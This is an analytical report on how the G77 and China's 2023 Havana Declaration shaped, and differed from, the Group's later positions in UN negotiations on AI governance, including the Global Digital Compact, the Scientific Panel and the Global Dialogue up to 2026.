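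He went further on AI than the leaders did in September. He said the Compact could explore developing "norms, principles and regulatory standards on the use of AI", with the effective participation of developing countries and help for them to build their skills. He also said that countries should share their knowledge of emerging technologies, and that the use of AI should take the Geneva principles into account "as appropriate". He cited a UN estimate that AI might add $13 trillion to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

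None of the language on norms and standards for AI reached the summit text. In paragraph 27 the leaders supported "enabling regulatory and governance frameworks", but these were for science and innovation generally and were to follow national priorities. The leaders did not ask for developing countries to help write the rules for AI, so the text leaves open who would decide what counts as "ethical" or "reliable". The declaration therefore contained less on AI than the position Cuba had presented for the Group less than four months before.

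The gap between the speech and the declaration is real but not enormous. Guevara Rodríguez suggested exploring the possibility of standards, and the purpose he gave for them was to speed up sustainable development rather than to prevent harm. A speech for a session on AI can also go into more detail than a summit text that covers everything from vaccines to foreign debt and needs the whole bloc's agreement.

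### What the leaders left out

The declaration does not contain the phrase "emerging technologies", although the ministers had used it in 2022 and it was in the title of the May session. The leaders also did not address AI safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and of systems acting outside their operators' control, or military AI, such as weapons that select their own targets. They did not mention cybersecurity or digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and businesses can build services.

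The Group did have views on cybersecurity. On the same day as the statement on AI, another Cuban diplomat raised disinformation and online crime in the G77's *Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China* (2023). She welcomed progress on a UN convention against cybercrime and asked that the Compact not duplicate the work of a separate UN group on the security of information technology. The leaders may have left cybersecurity out of the Havana text because the Group was already dealing with it elsewhere. That does not explain the omission of AI safety, which Guevara Rodríguez had not raised in May either.

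Digital Watch's *Havana declaration*, a commentary from a site that follows digital policy, correctly noted that the leaders did not mention cybersecurity or digital public infrastructure. It also claimed that they never mentioned AI, but the end of paragraph 31 refers to it. It made a smaller error in saying that the prefix "e" was absent, since "e-commerce" appears in paragraph 34.

The commentary also said that the declaration supported "open-source models" and that this could shape the Group's approach to AI negotiations. It seems to have misread the phrase "open-science models" in paragraph 21. Open science means letting people read research, while open-source AI means letting people use and modify the model itself. The Geneva declaration covers the two subjects in separate paragraphs, and its list of software includes both open-source and proprietary products, with no preference for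 either. The Group might still come to favour open-source AI because it is cheap and easy to adapt, but paragraph 21 is not evidence that it had already done so.

Digital Watch wondered whether the leaders avoided AI for fear that it would distract from the digital divide. They did mention AI in one short clause, but this fear could plausibly explain why they didn't say more. Guevara Rodríguez had insisted in May that any discussion of AI needs to consider the "persistent digital divide", and the leaders put connectivity first in paragraph 31. The explanation is still a guess, because the commentary cited no negotiator or draft.

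The commentary offered two further guesses about why the declaration did not adopt the G20's language on digital public infrastructure, which India had promoted that year as G20 president. Either the Group had no time to adopt it, or China objected because of its own Belt and Road programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The first is easier to believe, because the G20 leaders met in New Delhi only a week before the Havana summit, when the Group's draft was already well advanced. The commentary gave no evidence of a Chinese objection.

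## How far have the Group's positions in UN talks on AI followed the declaration?

The Group took much of the Havana text into its next UN negotiation, but used less of it once the talks turned to AI. Its negotiators kept asking for money, skills and technology, but only occasionally raised monopolies and sanctions. They also demanded an equal say in how the world governs AI, which the leaders had not done in Havana.

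### December 2023: the Pact for the Future

On 11 December 2023, twelve weeks after the summit, governments met in New York to discuss what the Pact for the Future should include on science and technology. Cuba's delegation, still speaking for the Group, repeated whole passages of the declaration almost word for word without naming it. These included the call on developed countries to mobilise means of implementation from new and predictable resources, and the passages on aid, South-South cooperation and flexibilities in intellectual property rules.

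The leaders had rejected monopolies that "hinder" developing countries, but in December the Group's delegation asked only for recognition that monopolies "could hinder" technological development worldwide, especially in developing countries. The delegation dropped the leaders' statement that dominant states should not use technology for containment. It also asked for an "open, fair and inclusive" environment for science, but left out "non-discriminatory", the word the European Union objected to two years later. It did not mention sanctions.

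Cuba has more reason than most countries to complain about sanctions, so this was probably tactical. The leaders in Havana had to agree only among themselves, but the Pact also needed the consent of the United States and Europe.

The delegation made a new demand for "full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions about the international governance of AI. It wanted any governance framework to consider developing countries' needs, and linked this to technology transfer on favourable terms. It may have been thinking of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which was due to report that month. The Group's position on this point was closer to its AI statement of May 2023 than to the declaration.

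The delegation also complained that the Pact's proposed outline attached too many caveats to technology transfer, and recalled that the Group had objected to this in a letter of 17 August. The complaint therefore predates the Havana summit by a month. The letter also makes it more likely that the leaders left "mutually agreed terms" out of paragraph 11 on purpose, since the Group was already objecting to such qualifiers.

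### 2024: Kampala, the Compact and two resolutions on AI

The Group's leaders met again in January 2024, in Kampala. The Group of 77 and China's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024) welcomed the Havana Declaration and copied large parts of it. It restored the original passage on monopolies, including the reference to containment, only six weeks after the Group had used a milder version in New York. It also repeated the clause on "ethical, reliable, and more equitable" AI unchanged, without explaining what the clause meant.

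At the South Summit in Kampala, the Group made some changes to its Havana positions. It repeated the proposal for a technology framework with preferential access, but moved the demand to end "discriminatory restrictions" out of that paragraph and into a vaguer sentence elsewhere. It also asked for technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms" and agreed on more investment in digital public infrastructure, neither of which is in the Havana text. Because the South Summit outranks the Havana meeting, a delegate who wants authority for any of these points can now cite Kampala instead.

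Two General Assembly resolutions on AI followed, both adopted without a vote. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of March 2024, which helped make "safe, secure and trustworthy" the UN's usual description of good AI. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Its call for a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment for AI is close to the language of paragraph 10 of the Havana Declaration. Both powers thus accepted that poorer countries needed help with AI, but neither resolution adopted the Group's attack on monopolies.

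Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. Before that, more than ten states had broken the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). At the opening of the summit, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact. North Korea, a member of the Group, was among the amendment's co-sponsors. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed.

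The Compact is much more specific than paragraph 31 of the declaration. Governments made the international governance of AI one of the Compact's five objectives and promised partnerships to widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They also decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. One of the Compact's principles is that fair inclusion in the digital economy requires action on concentrated technological capacity and market power. This is the closest the Compact comes to the Group's complaint about monopolies, but it contains no accusation that any state uses technology to hold others back.

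The Group got much less on paragraph 39. Under the preferential access that the leaders proposed, a university in Senegal training a speech-recognition system for Wolof might have been entitled to computing time at a reduced price. The Compact instead offers it open models that anyone can download and a possible partnership. Technology transfer is again on mutually agreed terms. The Secretary-General's advisory body had recommended a Global Fund on AI a few days earlier, but governments asked him only to develop "voluntary" financing options that took this recommendation into account.

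Five days later the Group's foreign ministers met in New York. They recalled the Havana Declaration and asked a small trust fund for South-South projects to consider the summit's recommendations. They also said that they "looked forward to" the development of a Global Digital Compact, although the Assembly had just adopted it. The sentence evidently came from an earlier text, so any single repeated phrase may be weak evidence of the Group's position.

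On AI, however, the ministers had gone well beyond the Havana Declaration. They welcomed the China-led resolution, asked developed countries for long-term investment in AI capacity-building, and wanted developing countries to take part in norm-setting "with the United Nations at its center". They used the word "monopolies" for a narrower problem, the protection of digital public goods such as open-source software and open AI models. They also called for a global framework on data that would give developing countries a share of the benefits, including the financial ones.

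### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact left open how the two new AI bodies would work. Negotiations began in January 2025, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. Iraq chaired the Group that year, but Kenya negotiated on the Group's behalf for eight months. Mwaniki (2025), in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, called the result a major diplomatic win for Kenya.

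In February, Iraq's delegation asked for a panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists write the reports and governments elect the leadership and approve the main findings. In March it said that the Group "strongly rejects" a selection committee and sees no need for a high-level review of either body. The Group argued that the Panel needed political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. But under this model, governments with a stake in AI might tone down findings they disliked.

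The Assembly settled the matter on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Group lost most of the argument about structure:

| What the Group requested in February and March | What the Assembly decided in August |
|---|---|
| Government representatives form the Panel's plenary | Forty experts serve in a personal capacity; the Assembly appoints them from a list by the Secretary-General |
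| The Panel can commission new studies | The Panel assesses existing research |
| The Panel offers fellowships or training | No fellowships; the Panel's work should inform other capacity-building efforts |
| Governments have their own track in the Dialogue | Governments have a high-level segment within a meeting open to all stakeholders |
| The Dialogue leads to policy recommendations or shared frameworks | The Co-Chairs write a summary |
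| The Dialogue stays in one place | The Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York |
| Funding is fully transparent | Funding is voluntary and donors' contributions are public |

The Group did better on capacity-building, which Iraq's delegation described on the day of adoption as "first and foremost" among its priorities. The UN General Assembly's second draft, in June, had only two words on the subject, "capacity gaps", in its list of topics for the Dialogue. By July, the fourth draft had a full provision on access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries, and a new paragraph encouraging UN agencies to give "tailored assistance". Both are in the final resolution, but the agencies have to help within their existing resources.

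The final text also requires "due consideration" of candidates that governments nominate for the Panel. Those words were in the June draft, gone by July and back in August. The Group had wanted a meaningful part in nominations, so this looks like a late success, although the drafts don't show who asked for each change. The planned review also became less of a threat to the two bodies. Under the June draft, the Assembly was to review both in its eighty-second session, but the adopted text says only that it "may" then consider whether their terms of reference continue.

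States seem to have argued longest over what the Dialogue should produce. Under the June draft, the later review of the Compact would include a chapter on AI. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains that the third draft provided for consultations on a separate resolution, which the fourth dropped. The July text replaced the consultations with formal negotiations on a "declaration" about AI governance. In August these were reduced to consultations, led by the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue, on "common understandings". The Group had wanted "a clear outcome", and common understandings are a weak one, but they at least require governments to discuss what they agree on.

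Iraq's delegation warned others not to mistake the Group's flexibility for a willingness to give up its core priorities, and then joined the consensus. None of the Group's four statements in these talks from January to August mentioned Havana, sanctions, monopolies or technology transfer. The first referred to the WSIS principles instead. The talks were about designing two institutions, so some of these subjects would have been out of place. But the Group was free to say what the institutions should study, and its list of possible topics for the Panel included digital divides and gaps in governance, but not market power or export controls.

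The WSIS review ended that December with resolution 80/173. Governments reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis texts and their aim of closing digital divides. They also made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion open to governments, companies and civil society, a permanent UN forum. Digital Watch had interpreted the Havana Declaration as outlining the Group's course up to this review. The review kept the old texts as the basis for digital cooperation, as the Group's leaders had wanted, but many other states had wanted this too.

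### The first Dialogue, under Uruguay's chairmanship

When preparations for the first Global Dialogue started in January 2026, the Group used its opening statement to ask for "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", especially from developed to developing countries. It also wanted developing countries to build and expand their own AI capabilities. That is more ambitious than the "access and use" in paragraph 31 of the declaration, though the leaders had also mentioned "development" there. The Group welcomed the Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing and did not mention sanctions or the proposed Global Fund.

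Both appeared in April, when Uruguay's delegation commented on the draft programme. It noted that the Global Fund on AI was missing and proposed discussing it under capacity-building. It also wanted the Dialogue to consider how unilateral coercive measures affect developing countries' ability to develop and benefit from AI. This second request is the clearest case of the Group applying one of its main Havana complaints to AI. A country under sanctions, for example, might be unable to pay for cloud computing even if it had the money and the engineers.

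The delegation also raised subjects that the leaders had not addressed in Havana. It asked for a discussion of AI's effects on jobs, the accountability of technology companies, the energy and water that AI data centres use, and the minerals needed to build AI hardware, which often come from the Global South. Developing countries mostly appear in the declaration as buyers who cannot get the technology, but in the delegation's account they also supply some of its raw materials and bear some of the environmental damage.

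Much of the April statement was about practical matters. The Group asked the Co-Chairs to keep avoiding parallel sessions, for the sake of small delegations. It also asked what progress there had been on travel support, which would help governments that cannot afford the flight to Geneva use their right to participate. Resolution 79/325 relies on voluntary donors for this support.

In May, Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group, came closest to the declaration's complaint about monopolies. It said that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control data, infrastructure and computing power. That phrase leaves China, a leading AI power, out of the main criticism. But the Group now named corporations as well as states, while paragraph 10 had addressed only states. It also said that voluntary approaches were not enough to deal with systemic risks, and it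 wanted safeguards against bias, discrimination and the misuse of AI for surveillance.

The Group was much more cautious about restrictions than its leaders had been in paragraph 33, where they opposed any limit on access to communications equipment. In May the delegation said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined", which a government could accept without lifting any of its export controls. The delegation also asked for technology transfer on "fair and equitable terms", which is vaguer than the preferential terms the Group had requested elsewhere.

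The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as Co-Chairs. Uruguay's delegation said there that for the Group AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". The delegation cited the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, which found that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. The Group could now support its old complaint with findings from a panel it had helped to create.

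The delegation asked for permanent capacity-building that strengthens institutions such as universities and regulators, not just occasional training. It also wanted the voluntary financing options to come into operation, the Dialogue to help countries find partners for practical projects, and the UN's AI activities to be better coordinated. It described the next AI divide as one of "access to the capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop and govern AI as well as use it.

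The speech was the Group's most public statement on AI and one of its least confrontational. It does not mention sanctions, monopolies or restrictions on technology, and it does not name the Global Fund. It mentions technology transfer once, without specifying any terms, and reduces the environmental concerns of April to a wish for "environmentally responsible" AI. The Group had hardly abandoned these subjects, since the same delegation had raised most of them in the previous three months. It probably wanted its speech at the first Dialogue to attract partners and donors, and attacking some of them would not have helped.

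### Citation and resemblance

The Group still cites the Havana summit, but mostly in discussions of science and technology in general. In March 2026, at a briefing on the UN's annual science forum, Uruguay's delegation recalled that the leaders had underlined the role of science in economic diversification, competitiveness, resilience and sustainable development. The words "competitiveness" and "resilience" do not appear in the English text of the declaration published by the Group of 77. The delegation also requested technology transfer on "preferential and concessional terms", which matches the Kampala text better than the Havana one.

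By contrast, none of the Group's statements described here from the AI talks of 2025 and 2026 mentions Havana. They often reuse wording from the Group's previous statement on AI. The January 2026 text repeats a long sentence about the lack of connectivity and skills from January 2025, even though the chair had changed. In May 2026 Uruguay called the meeting "a key milestone" in harnessing AI for sustainable development, repeating a sentence Iraq's delegation had used at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. Diplomats who inherit agreed language have little reason to go back to a summit declaration with one clause on AI.

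Several of the positions also have closer sources than the declaration. The Global Fund came from the Secretary-General's advisory body, and the idea of a government-run panel came from the IPCC. The phrase "safe, secure, trustworthy", which the Group used in Geneva, comes from the US-led resolution. In October 2023, a month after the summit, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that obstruct AI development. The initiative is a more direct precedent for the April and May statements than the declaration's paragraphs 8 and 10, which China also supported but which do not mention AI.
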